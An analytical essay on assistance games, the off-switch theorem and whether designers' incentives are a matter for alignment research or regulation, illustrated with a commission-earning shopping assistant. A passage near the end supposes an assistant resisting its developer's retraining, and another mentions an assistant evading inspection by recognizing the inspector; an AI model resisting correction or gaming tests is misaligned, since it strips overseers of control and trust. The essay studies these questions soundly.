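# Separating technical alignment from the governance of AI designers

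## Assistance games, their designers and the proposed division of labor

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people want. Much of the field frames that work in terms of preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) sets out the view that a system is aligned with one person if it acts to satisfy that person's preferences as fully as it can. The assistance game is a mathematical formulation of this approach, which is called preference-based alignment.

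An assistance game is a two-player game in which a machine tries to maximize a person's payoff without knowing at first what that payoff is. Alan Fern and colleagues studied an early version in 2014. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the definition that later work builds on, and the framework was first known by the paper's title, or CIRL for short. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, has since argued that such games could help keep very capable AI under human control. Neither player represents the company that builds the machine, though that company may have its own aims.

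### How the game works

The person's payoff depends on a parameter, $\theta$, which stands for whatever she wants. At the start, chance draws $\theta$ from a known distribution and reveals it to her alone. In each round both players see the state of the world, $s$. She takes an action $a^H$, the machine takes an action $a^R$, and both receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. Each therefore tries to make the same quantity as large as possible:

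$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The payoff is common because the same function $R$ scores both players. The machine begins with a probability distribution over the possible values of $\theta$ and revises it as it observes what the person does.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person and a robot making office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person, a number between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. She moves first and can make two items; the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.52. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04 to her, because one of each is worth only 1. But a robot that sees two paperclips will infer that she strongly prefers them and make 90, worth 46.8, when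 50 of each would have been worth 50. If the robot reads one of each as a sign that she values the two about equally, she should make one of each. She loses 0.04 in the first round and gains 3.2 in the second. The shared score alone gives her an incentive to teach and the robot an incentive to learn.

In an assistance game, the robot's objective is always to obtain reward for the person, rather than to pursue her goals as its own. If she wants coffee, it makes coffee for her. An older technique, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a goal from behavior, and a robot that inferred and adopted the goal of someone making her morning coffee would want coffee itself. The structure of assistance games also underlies the framework's safety results. For example, *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by the same four researchers, argues that a machine unsure of a person's wishes has reason to let her switch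 it off.

For years researchers solved only toy versions of assistance games. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant that helps a player build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than $10^{400}$. Both players gain a point for each correct block and lose a point for each wrong one. With a simulated player, the assistant built about a quarter of the house and saved the player around 65 actions out of 245. Human participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate that helper. When a participant broke one misplaced block, the assistant often removed the others like it.

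The newest theory also assumes a common payoff. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) let the person's preferences change from round to round and ask how quickly two players can learn to coordinate. They find this hard even in a setting they describe as having an "absence of strategic misalignment in utilities."

### The designer, who is not in the game

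The designer is the person or organization that decides whose payoff a system serves, then builds and deploys it. The designer must choose $R$ and the range of values that $\theta$ can take, and set the machine's starting beliefs. In the Minecraft study, the designers were the researchers. Before any game began, they picked the collection of houses, wrote the scoring rule, and built their simulated player partly from 18 recorded sessions with five people.

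While trying to get a weaker training method to work in that study, Laidlaw and colleagues experimented with rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. They noted that this "no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous," because the assistant might gain by keeping the human from acting. They meant no harm, and the change barely helped, but it shows that a designer can remove the common payoff without either player having a say.

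The founding paper barely allows for a designer whose interests differ from the person's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their model with the principal–agent problem in economics, in which an employer must find incentives for an employee who has his own desires. In AI, they write, misalignment "arises entirely from the information asymmetry" between the person and the robot, because if we could characterize the right reward function, we could program it in. Russell makes a similar comparison in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, where the robot "has no interests of its own" and "we are building one of the agents in order to benefit the other." That may well be true of the robot, but the "we" in both passages is a designer who already wants what the person wants.

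The mathematics also doesn't require the person served to be the one who uses the machine. On the podcast AXRP, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, first author of the founding paper, suggested that work on assistance games could help a company like Facebook convey to its recommender system what content it wants to promote. In another of his examples, the human player is, in effect, a firm designing household robots. These are legitimate uses of the model, but they mean that unless the human player is identified, "the machine serves the human player" is a weaker assurance than it sounds.

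The rest of this discussion uses the example of a company that offers a free shopping assistant and earns a commission on each purchase made through it. A shopper tells the assistant that she needs winter boots. It asks her a few questions, tracks which pairs she rejects, and places an order. The company is the designer. The shopper is the user, meaning the person who operates the system or is served by it. Third parties are people affected by the system who neither build nor use it, such as the family that shares her budget or a small bootmaker who pays no commission and drops down the assistant's list.

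The company could build either of two assistance games. In one, the human player is the shopper, and the assistant learns what boots she wants. In the other, the human player is the company, the assistant learns what the company wants, and the shopper is part of the environment, as the weather would be for a farming robot. Both are proper assistance games, in which the assistant and the human player share a payoff.

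The company can also do something less visible: keep the shopper as the human player but omit something from the list of things she might care about, such as regretting a purchase or buying nothing at all. Hadfield-Menell described a similar gap to AXRP, saying that Facebook has features for how much people engage with the site but none for how much they regret engaging with it. Such an omission can be an honest oversight or a choice that is convenient for the company, and someone looking at the finished system may have trouble telling which.

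An assistance game with several humans still leaves out the designer. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study a robot that acts for several humans with differing payoffs, and ask how to stop them from misleading it about what they want. Somebody outside the game decided that the robot should maximize the sum of those humans' payoffs.

Korinek and Balwit (2022) come closer to the problem in *Aligned with Whom?*. They call a system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals and socially aligned if it takes account of everyone it affects. Yet they use "operator" for whoever creates, operates and controls the system, while acknowledging in a footnote that these could be different entities. The company creates and controls the shopping assistant, but the shopper operates it, so "aligned with its operator" could mean aligned with either of them.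 Designer and user are therefore kept separate here.

### Why designers depart from what users want

A benevolent designer wants the system to serve the people the guarantee is meant to protect. Korinek and Balwit observe that a perfectly altruistic operator would close the gap between direct and social alignment, though they add that such an altruist becomes a dictator once her idea of what society wants differs from what it actually wants. So even a benevolent designer needs some outside check. Other designers fall short of benevolence for different reasons, which call for different remedies.

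A malicious designer wants to cause harm, either for its own sake or to get something it can't get otherwise. A malicious company might, for example, build a shopping assistant to collect users' card numbers. Telling the company what users prefer is pointless, and it will evade any rule it can.

The commercially motivated designer bears the shopper no ill will, but it earns more when she buys, so it tunes the assistant toward purchases. Usually, a sale that pleases her also makes the company money. Their interests conflict when the better boots carry the lower commission, or when she doesn't need boots. A fine large enough to outweigh the extra commission might change this company's behavior, but it would do much less to deter a thief who doesn't expect to be caught.

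Another kind of designer is pushed by competitors. It would rather build a neutral assistant and charge a subscription, but its rivals take commissions and give theirs away, and shoppers can see the price far more easily than the bias. If it holds out alone, it loses its customers to firms that behave worse. Appealing to its conscience would accomplish nothing, but it might welcome a rule that bound every firm at once.

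A developer's motive is hard to infer from the system alone. Korinek and Balwit describe a developer, Mark, whose recommendation model maximizes engagement on a social network and in doing so increases political polarization. In one version, Mark is dismayed, and they treat the case as a failure to specify his goal properly. In another, he learns of the effect and changes nothing, and they call it a failure of social alignment. The model and its effects are the same in both versions, but better methods for learning what Mark wants would help only in the first.

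### The division of labor and its three claims

Defenders of assistance games argue that the framework explains how a machine can serve a given payoff, and that regulators are responsible for making companies choose an acceptable one. Critics object that a guarantee that depends on a well-meaning designer does not ensure safety, because the people who need protection rarely get to choose the designer.

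The defense amounts to dividing the work between alignment researchers and regulators. Korinek and Balwit make much the same distinction for AI in general, saying that direct alignment calls for more robust implementation and that social alignment makes governance more important. However, they are not defending assistance games, and they insist that systems need both kinds of alignment. Among critics, the researcher Andrew Critch argues that progress on aligning one system with one person is "inadequate for ensuring existential safety," by which he means preventing risks on the scale of human extinction. He is more concerned with a society of many people and many AI systems than with the motives of any one designer. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* objects to a broader habit of leaving the hard part to another field: the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls alignment a technical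 problem, and computer scientists say that ethics lies outside their field.

The defense combines three claims that are better judged separately. The names used for them here are labels of convenience and not established terms.

The scope claim is that designers' incentives lie outside the formal framework and so are no flaw in it. A theorem about assistance games is a conditional guarantee, a statement of the form "if these conditions hold, the system is safe," and the common payoff is one of the conditions. A company that builds its commission into the payoff has not refuted the theorem. It has built a machine to which the theorem, read as a promise to the shopper, does not apply. Hadfield-Menell's own description fits this reading: he told AXRP that assistance games are "first and foremost" an analytical tool, and that merely building today's systems as solutions to them would not meaningfully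 reduce existential risk. (His reason was the weakness of current methods for tracking uncertainty, and had nothing to do with designers.)

The scope claim is enough to defend the mathematics without the other two claims. But it doesn't protect the shopper, because a true conditional guarantees her nothing when its condition is false.

The coverage claim, that regulation can and will supply the condition the framework assumes, fills that gap. Either part of the claim could fail. A regulator may be unable to tell a recommendation that suits the shopper from one that pays the company better, especially when the two usually coincide. Or it may be able to tell but lack the staff, legal powers or political backing to act. Russell himself, in the essay on control, calls enforcement "more problematic" than design and points to the failure to contain malware.

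The independence claim is that each half of the work can be done without changing the difficulty of the other. If that is false, the division of labor can fail even if regulators are coping well today. Suppose researchers find a much better way to make a machine pursue whatever payoff it is given. The company can now use that method to pursue commissions more precisely, with fewer clumsy errors for an inspector to notice, so the technical success has made the regulators' work harder. The division requires regulation that covers the systems alignment research will produce, and evidence that regulators can handle current systems carries over only if the research has not made regulation harder.

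The dependence can also be helpful. Critch argues that governments rarely demand what looks technically impossible, so computer scientists who publish a working method make it legitimate to demand its use. A large company can more easily claim that nobody could comply if the method is ten years of research away than if it is one year away. Russell similarly expects policymakers to need agreed design templates before they can tell what regulation makes sense. If they are right, the independence claim is false, though in a way that favors safety. Researchers and regulators would have to plan together, and "that is a matter for regulators" would be a poor reason for researchers to stop thinking about designers.

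The claims differ in kind, so they need different evidence. The scope claim depends on definitions and proofs, and no corporate scandal can count against it. The coverage claim is about institutions. Economic models can show when a fine or an audit would change a company's choice, which bears on the "can" in that claim, but only the record of laws and their enforcement bears on the "will." The conduct of companies with systems already on the market indicates how large a gap regulators have to close. Evidence on independence is the hardest to get, because it has to show one half of the work changing the other. Two kinds of study can help: experiments that test whether an AI model that follows instructions well will also follow its developer's instructions against its user's interests, and economic models of how a technical advance changes what rival companies find profitable.

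## Formal results: what an assistance game guarantees, and to whom

*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) states two results that make up most of the formal case for assistance games. The first is that a robot that solves the game has non-negative value to humans, under certain assumptions about its prior (the probability distribution over possible payoffs that it starts with). The second is that a robot that is uncertain about a person's preferences has a non-negative incentive to let her switch it off. These results protect the shopper in the earlier example only if the company makes her the human player in the game and the other conditions also hold for her.

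### Value to the person

Russell had wanted such a result for some years. His slides on the Future of Life Institute's website (2017) list a "desired theorem" under which the human is "provably better off with the robot." His 2022 essay cites the founding paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues for the result. The three theorems in that paper's main text are instead about how to solve the game and how a person should demonstrate what she wants, but the basic argument for non-negative value is short.

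Suppose the machine can always do nothing, and that doing nothing leaves the person exactly where she would be without it. Write $V(\pi^H, \pi^R)$ for the expected total reward when she follows policy $\pi^H$ and the machine follows policy $\pi^R$. Let $\pi^H_0$ be what she would do alone and $\varnothing$ the policy of doing nothing. The best pair of policies can't be worse than this particular pair:

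$$\max_{\pi^H,\,\pi^R} V(\pi^H, \pi^R) \;\geq\; V(\pi^H_0, \varnothing)$$

The gap between the two sides is what the machine is worth to her, and it is never below zero.

An assistance game's guarantee holds on average over the prior, not for each person. Suppose an assistant cannot ask questions, and a purchase is worth 6 to nine out of ten shoppers and −10 to the tenth. Buying for everyone yields 4.4 per shopper on average, so the assistant buys, and the tenth shopper loses 10.

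The average is also only as good as the prior, which is why Russell mentions assumptions about its "support and bias." The support is the set of payoffs to which the prior gives a probability above zero. A machine that updates by Bayes' rule multiplies each old probability by the likelihood of the evidence, so a payoff that starts with zero probability stays there whatever the person does. Bias is a tilt toward the wrong payoffs, and the harm it does depends on how the machine learns.

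*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example with toy blocks. A person and a robot are building one of two small structures, and only the person knows which. Two blocks are already in place. Her structure needs the next block at the side, while the other needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The robot uses conventional inverse learning, so it interprets her moves as if she were working alone. If it initially assigns her structure probability $b$, it raises that to $2b/(1+b)$ when she places a block at the side. With $b = 0.3$ the result is 0.46, so the robot still considers the other structure more likely and completes it. If she places a block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side and again completes the wrong structure. Whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong structure, she has no move that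 prevents the mistake.

The proposed remedy is for the robot to treat the human's moves as deliberate signals. In the class of games studied, the human can then convey any of the candidate goals, whatever the robot believed at first. Better inference can therefore sometimes overcome a bad prior, but it can't recover a goal the designer never included among the candidates.

The inequality above also assumes that the two players find the best pair of policies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that programming both of them to follow a coordinated plan is "clearly infeasible in reality." Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give algorithms for two separate learners in repeated play that guarantee, in the long run, a fraction $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the score that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction,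 given a standard assumption in complexity theory. This is an advance, but it is weaker than a guarantee of non-negative value. If a person could get 80% of the best joint score with the assistant idle, the assistant could still make her worse off under a 63% guarantee.

### Why the machine allows switch-off

In *The Off-Switch Game*, a robot is considering an action worth $U$ to a person. She knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, which yields $U$, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

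If she chooses rationally, she allows the action when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative. Waiting therefore yields the larger of $U$ and 0, written $\max(U, 0)$. For every possible value of $U$,

$$\max(U,0) \geq U \quad \text{and} \quad \max(U,0) \geq 0.$$

Taking expectations preserves both inequalities, so $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$ is at least $\mathbb{E}[U]$ and at least 0. It is therefore at least as large as the greater of the two:

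$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\geq\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

The left side is what the robot expects from waiting, and the right side is the best it can expect from deciding alone. The difference is the robot's incentive to leave the switch working, which the paper calls $\Delta$. If the robot's best guess is that the action is good, $\Delta$ equals the expected loss that her veto would prevent. If its best guess is that the action is bad, $\Delta$ equals the expected gain that her approval would allow. The incentive is strictly positive whenever the robot gives some probability to both a good and a bad outcome, and zero when the robot is already certain which it will be.

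The same reasoning underlies a familiar result in decision theory, that free information never lowers the expected payoff of someone who uses it well. Here, the robot learns from the human's decision whether $U$ is above or below zero.

The inequality depends on several features of the setup. One is that an approved action is worth as much as one taken immediately. Another is that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about $U$. The four researchers acknowledge that if the robot could learn about her preferences in another way, it might disable the switch, gather that information, and then decide for itself. A shopping assistant with access to her messages and past returns is roughly in that position. The most important feature for the dispute about designers is that the person at the switch chooses by the same $U$ that the robot is trying to maximize.

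### When the person errs

People sometimes approve things they will regret and refuse things they would have liked. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car carrying an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has fairly good information about what it ought to do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to show the child "a big red off switch."

When the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the paper derives

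$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{d\pi^H}{dU}\right] - |\mu| \Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi^H$ is the probability that she allows the action, and its derivative measures how much more willing she becomes as the action gets better for her. $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. So the robot has more reason to wait when it is very uncertain and she is discerning, and less when it is confident and her choices are close to random. If $\Delta$ is negative, the robot takes the action without waiting if it thinks the action is good, and switches itself off if it thinks the action is bad.

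*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) separates two outcomes of waiting for a person's approval: a gain when she allows a good action and a loss when she allows a bad one. For a company that writes the confirmation screen, the loss is the greater concern, because the wording and layout of a question can make people more likely to click yes.

### The shopping assistant, worked through

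Suppose buying a pair of boots is worth either +6 or −10 to the shopper, with equal probability. She knows which, perhaps because she knows whether she already has a decent pair, but the assistant doesn't.

If the assistant maximizes her expected payoff, buying at once yields $\frac{1}{2}(6) + \frac{1}{2}(-10) = -2$. Doing nothing yields 0. If it asks, she says yes to the good purchase and no to the bad one, which yields $\frac{1}{2}(6) + \frac{1}{2}(0) = 3$. So it asks, and its incentive to leave her veto in place is 3, the gain over doing nothing.

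If the shopper answers wrongly with probability $\varepsilon$ in either case, asking yields $3 - 8\varepsilon$, so the assistant should still ask as long as $\varepsilon$ is below 3/8. Above that, it should buy nothing. If the purchase is instead worth +10 or −6, the threshold is the same, but above it the assistant will buy without asking. The assistant acts on the error rate that the company programmed into it, so a company that wanted fewer questions could set that rate above 3/8, even if shoppers err less often.

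Now suppose the values are again +6 and −10 and the shopper makes no mistakes, but the assistant serves the company. The company earns a commission of 5 on every sale and does not care whether the boots suit her.

| Whose payoff the assistant serves | Who can veto | Buy at once | Do nothing | Ask first | What the assistant does | Shopper's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopper | Shopper | −2 | 0 | 3 | Asks her | 3 |
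| Company | Shopper | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | Buys without asking | −2 |
| Company | Company | 5 | 0 | 5 | Buys, with or without asking the company | −2 |

In the middle row, the shopper would refuse half the time, and each refusal costs the company a commission. The assistant learns nothing from her refusals about what the company wants. *The Off-Switch Game* covers this case, in which a person's decisions are unrelated to $U$. Waiting is then no better than leaving the action to chance, and the robot does at least as well by acting on its best guess. The switch-off theorem doesn't apply, because the shopper holds the veto but the assistant serves the company.

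The theorem does apply in the last row. The company would approve every purchase, so asking the company and buying at once both yield 5. The incentive to defer is therefore zero, which satisfies the theorem's requirement that it be non-negative. The assistant would leave the company's off switch alone, and the company could stop it at any time. The company could truthfully tell a regulator that the assistant is "provably controllable", even though the shopper can still expect to lose 2.

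### Where the designer's choices enter

One section of *The Off-Switch Game* considers a designer, $D$, who programs the robot for a customer she hasn't met, using market research to estimate what customers want. She could make the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants, which would strengthen its incentive to defer but make it less useful, especially when it has many possible actions. The robot is most valuable when its uncertainty matches the evidence. But the analysis gives $D$ no payoff of her own and measures her choices by their value to the customer. If $D$ earns a commission, she has other reasons to choose one prior over another.

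A designer's interests can enter through at least five choices. The most basic is whom the human player represents. For example, the company could choose itself. *The Off-Switch Game* suggests that the two players could represent a person and a robot or, at the extreme, the whole human race and all AI systems.

A company that keeps the shopper in that role can still decide which preferences the prior includes and how likely each one is. Suppose the annoyance of being asked is a loss of 0.5 to her. If the assistant believes that a purchase is bad for her with probability $q$, asking beats buying only when $10q$ is more than 0.5, or $q$ is above 5%. If the company sets $q$ to 4% at the start, the assistant buys without asking, and if the true figure is one-half, she can expect to lose 2 on each purchase until returns or complaints change the estimate. The company might have arrived at 4% by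 surveying only its happiest customers, deliberately or not. If it sets $q$ to zero, even her complaints won't change the estimate. Russell's essay also cites a finding that an assistant will generally avoid disturbing parts of the world whose value to people it doesn't know, but this caution covers only things the designer included in its model.

Most real assistants affect more than one person, so someone must decide how much each person's payoff counts. Suppose the assistant maximizes the shopper's payoff plus $w$ times the commission, and the shopper keeps her veto. Buying at once yields $-2 + 5w$ and asking yields $3 + 2.5w$, so the assistant asks if $w$ is less than 2. The shopper then does as well as she would with an assistant that served her alone.

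A veto protects her from purchases that are worse than buying nothing, but it does little to stop the assistant from steering her to her second-best option. For example, there might be two pairs of boots, one worth 6 to her that pays no commission and another worth 4 to her that pays 5. If the assistant shows her only one pair, it will show her the second whenever $w$ is above 0.4. She accepts because 4 is better than nothing, and she never learns about the first pair.

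The game doesn't determine $w$, and how to choose it is a question in ethics and economics. Russell's slides on the Future of Life Institute website (2019) give a result from the economist John Harsanyi that applies when people share the same expectations about the future. Any policy that can't be improved for one of them without hurting another then maximizes a weighted sum of their payoffs, but the result doesn't specify the weights. The slides also propose to "zero out" preferences such as sadism and envy, which most people would probably accept. But a designer could use the same setting to zero out a shopper's wish to be left alone. Fickinger and colleagues study how far people are discouraged from misleading the robot because doing so means acting against their own preferences. That deterrent applies to people who make choices inside the game, but not to the company when it sets $w$.

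Holding the switch helps someone only if they use it well. Suppose the company has to let the shopper confirm each purchase, and she approves every good purchase and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of bad ones. Asking is then worth $3 - 5\varepsilon$ to her and $2.5(1 + \varepsilon)$ to the company. If she clicks through every confirmation screen, $\varepsilon$ is 1, so she expects −2 and the company expects 5, the same as if it had never asked. She holds the switch whatever the value of $\varepsilon$, but the company gains from any design that makes her less likely to think before deciding on a purchase.

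The last choice, who may retrain the assistant, isn't a move in either game. Each result holds for a machine whose payoff and prior stay fixed while the game is played, but an assistant that serves the shopper in January can be updated to serve commissions in February. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the assistant a reason to defer to the person it serves, but not to anyone else. An assistant that served the shopper would expect the February update to lower her payoff from 3 to −2, and within the model it would have reason to resist if it could. Few companies would sell a product that refused their updates, and a machine that resists its developer's corrections poses obvious dangers. In practice the company keeps the power to retrain, so the shopper's guarantee lasts only until the next version.

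### Assistance games at larger scale

The Minecraft study by Laidlaw and colleagues had far more possible goals than earlier assistance games, which had fewer than 20. The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but the resulting assistants built only between 0 and about 7% of the house, even after the training was adjusted to encourage building. The assistants lost points for incorrect blocks, so early in training they mostly learned to leave the blocks alone.

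The paper's own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting what the person wants from deciding how to act. A neural network predicts which type of block belongs at each location and what the person will do next. A search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero then uses those predictions to compare possible actions. With the same simulated player, this assistant built 27% of the house.

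The researchers set the payoff, as described earlier. In the study with human participants, each person built the same assigned house five times, so even the humans were working toward a goal the researchers had given them. That is a sensible way to test whether an assistant can infer a hidden goal, and this one could, but it didn't test whether the goal was the participant's own. Strong performance also doesn't show that a trained network has the incentives in the theorems, which concern a machine that actually solves the game. Training rewards good behavior in the situations it covers, and a network may behave well there without weighing its uncertainty as the theory's robot does.

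Laidlaw and colleagues also outline how to train chatbots in the same way. A developer would collect many written descriptions of tasks that people might want done. One language model would play a person with one of those tasks, and the assistant would talk with that simulated person without seeing the description. Another model, which can see the description, would then judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would gain nothing by fooling the simulated person, because the judge scores the result against the description. This would address a weakness of current training, which relies on human ratings and can reward answers that merely look good.

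In the shopping example, the company would write the descriptions and instruct the judge. "Buy winter boots" and "decide whether to buy winter boots" are both reasonable descriptions of what a customer might want. An assistant trained only on the first would get the highest score for a purchase the customer regrets, without having to deceive anyone.

The designer makes the same choice under the 2026 theory. In the model of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the assistant never sees the person's preference, but after each round it sees the reward they both received. A commercial assistant would need a measurable substitute for that reward, such as a star rating, a completed sale or the absence of a return, and the company would decide which to record. If it recorded completed sales, the algorithm could still achieve the proven 63% of the best possible score, but that score would measure sales.

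### What this means for the scope claim

The scope claim, that designers' incentives are no flaw in the framework, still holds as a defense of the theorems. Wherever the shopper lost in the example, either she wasn't the person the assistant served or some other condition of the guarantee failed for her. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) likewise makes serving the human player part of the game's definition. It describes the assistance game as a kind of signalling game, in which one player sends messages and the other responds, distinguished by the responder's aim of maximizing the sender's utility. Models without that common payoff exist, but they are not models of assistance games.

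The company is only partly outside the framework. Its motive is outside, since no symbol in the game stands for its profits, but the designer must still specify the human player, the set of possible payoffs, the prior, the weights and the assumed error rate before anyone can solve the game. Researchers can therefore study how much a guarantee weakens when someone sets those inputs in their own favor, without modeling the company. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac did something close to this when they asked what happens if a robot starts out confident in the wrong goal, although they had honest error in mind. That the company's motive is outside the framework is no reason to leave this work to regulators.

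These inputs can also be hard to infer from behavior. With a single pair of boots, an assistant that gives the commission a weight of 1.9 asks the same question as one that gives it no weight, and the shopper receives the same 3. An inspector who watched only those conversations could not tell the two assistants apart. She would have to look at the payoff or test them on a choice between two pairs.

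## Arguments for and against leaving designers to regulators

Even if the scope claim holds, the division of labor depends on two further claims, that researchers can do useful work while someone else deals with the company, and that this other party succeeds. Most people who have argued about this were writing about AI alignment in general, and their arguments usually bear on only one or two of the three claims.

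### Reasons to divide the work

The argument from logic supports only the scope claim. A proof that nobody can pick a lock isn't refuted by a burglar who has the key. Other safety proposals are also conditional. For example, Guaranteed Safe AI would combine a model of the world, a safety specification and a program that checks whether a system meets the specification. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, notes that its guarantees depend on the chosen specification and world model. If depending on conditions were a flaw in itself, every safety proof would seem to have it.

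A more practical argument is that technical alignment and the governance of designers take different skills. Working out what a shopper means when she rejects a pair of boots takes probability theory and a lot of computing, while stopping a company from hiding its commissions takes law, economics and investigators who can demand records. Few people are good at both, and researchers might never start the technical work if they waited for the political questions to be settled.

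*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) separates technical work from governance in its research program. Technical researchers would measure and improve how well AI systems comply with the law, while legal and governance researchers would design the institutions that make developers adopt the results. The paper calls these areas "independently useful," since a test of legal compliance is informative whether or not any regulation requires it. But it also predicts that the most fruitful projects will come from collaboration. For instance, a rule requiring developers to disclose the specifications their models follow could guide technical work. Each area can therefore be worth pursuing alone and still affect the other, so their separate usefulness does not establish the independence claim.

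Regulators also need a workable design before they can require one, as Russell and Critch both argue. Lending shows how technology can help regulators. Korinek and Balwit observe that it was harder to establish whether lending was biased when individual loan officers made the decisions than it is with an algorithm. An examiner can give an algorithm two applications that differ in a single detail and compare the answers. By making regulation more feasible, technology supports the coverage claim but weakens the independence claim.

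### How well the engineering analogy holds

Defenders can also point out that other branches of engineering separate a method from permission to use it. A structural engineer, for example, can calculate whether a bridge will carry forty-ton trucks without knowing who will collect the tolls. Planners and elected officials decide whether to build the bridge, and where.

The analogy with civil engineering works for the claim about scope. Running a highway through a wetland doesn't make the equations for beams wrong. Korinek and Balwit suggest borrowing the environmental impact assessment from civil engineering. Governments routinely require one for highways, airports and oil pipelines that they fund, permit or license. An AI impact assessment would estimate a system's risks and benefits for everyone it affects. Korinek and Balwit would consider making it mandatory for government projects and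 for systems with broad effects on society.

The analogy supports the coverage claim much less well. A bridge's owner loses money if it falls down, so the owner and the public mostly want the same thing from structural calculations. The shopping company, however, can make money when its assistant serves the shopper badly. This is more like the choice of a highway's route, where the owner and neighbors may well disagree and structural calculations protect nobody. A bridge also changes little after inspection, whereas the company can change its assistant overnight. An assessment made before construction therefore suits a highway better than a product with monthly updates. For similar reasons, Großmann wants society to monitor the effects of AI continuously and not rely only on one-time certification.

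A better method of learning preferences might make a biased shopping assistant harder to catch, because the assistant would be better at predicting which shoppers were likely to notice the bias. Highway engineering differs in this respect, since a better beam doesn't make it harder to see where the highway goes.

Civil engineers don't fully separate technical work from regulation. They help write the building codes that set the loads a structure must bear and the margin of safety it must have. In many places only a licensed engineer may sign the drawings, and professional codes commonly put the public's safety ahead of the client's wishes. Engineers are therefore part of the enforcement. If alignment researchers copied this arrangement, they would take on duties concerning designers, which is close to the opposite of leaving designers to regulators.

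### What the usual distinctions separate

In an interview with AXRP (2021), the researcher Paul Christiano gave the narrowest definition of alignment, "intent alignment," which means that an AI is trying to do what you want it to do. Korinek and Balwit quote an earlier version, in which a system is aligned with an operator H if it is "trying to do what H wants it to do." On this definition, an assistant that does its best to earn commissions is aligned with the company. Korinek and Balwit point out that H might want something that does great harm to others.

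That is no objection to the definition, which picks out one problem for researchers to work on. But the definition supports only the scope claim, because it implies nothing about whether regulators can deal with what H wants. Critics also doubt that following intentions is enough, even when nobody means harm. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that AI systems can reshape the intentions they are supposed to follow.

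Some writers on governance accept a similar split and leave the remaining work to the law. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (2026) argues that a system can follow its operator's intentions without serving public values. It describes regulation as a "value translation layer" that turns democratic principles into requirements such as impact assessments and transparency registers. This fairly describes what regulation would have to do under the division of labor, but it doesn't show that regulators can do it.

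Korinek and Balwit argue that regulating the operator would be enough only if the operator complies perfectly with society's norms and the system does exactly what the operator wants. If either condition fails, they favor imposing norms on the AI system directly. A profit-seeking company has less room to misbehave if its systems have to pass enforceable tests, even if its motives never improve.

In the shopping example, the law could require the company to treat its customers fairly, or it could require the assistant to rank boots the same way regardless of commissions. An inspector could check compliance with the second rule by submitting the same request twice with the commissions swapped. To write that rule well, though, regulators would need to know how such assistants work and how a company might get around the test, for example by recognizing the inspector. They would therefore need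 help from technical researchers while drafting the law, and those researchers would need to know its purpose.

Another part of Korinek and Balwit's argument implies a limit on what regulators can supply. Members of a society may agree that outcome A is better than both B and C but disagree about which of B and C is better. In other cases, majority votes can go in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. Korinek and Balwit summarize a proof by the economist Kenneth Arrow as showing that no method of combining people's preferences avoids such problems in general except letting one person dictate. They conclude that a socially aligned system has to respect the rankings on which people broadly agree, and that those rankings leave many choices open.

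Most people would agree that a shopping assistant mustn't lie about whether boots are waterproof, but they might disagree about whether it may list a commission-paying pair first if it discloses the commission. A regulator can forbid the lie, but an assistance game needs a payoff that ranks every outcome. Unless the law says otherwise, the company will decide how to rank the other outcomes. So the coverage claim is plausible if it means that regulators can rule out the worst payoffs, but much less plausible if it means that they can choose the right one.

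### Gabriel and the "simple thesis"

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) argues that the technical and normative questions of alignment are connected. The technical question is how to encode values in AI systems so that they reliably do what they ought to do, and the normative question is which values to encode. This distinction makes the paper a natural source to cite for dividing the work, even though Gabriel draws it to argue for the connection.

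He doubts what he calls the simple thesis, that researchers could solve the technical problem in a way that lets us "load" whatever values we like later. A system trained by reinforcement learning tries to maximize its total numerical reward over time. That resembles act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness overall. It fits less well with the idea that people have rights which no amount of benefit to others can override. If so, researchers who choose reinforcement learning have already made some values easier to load than others.

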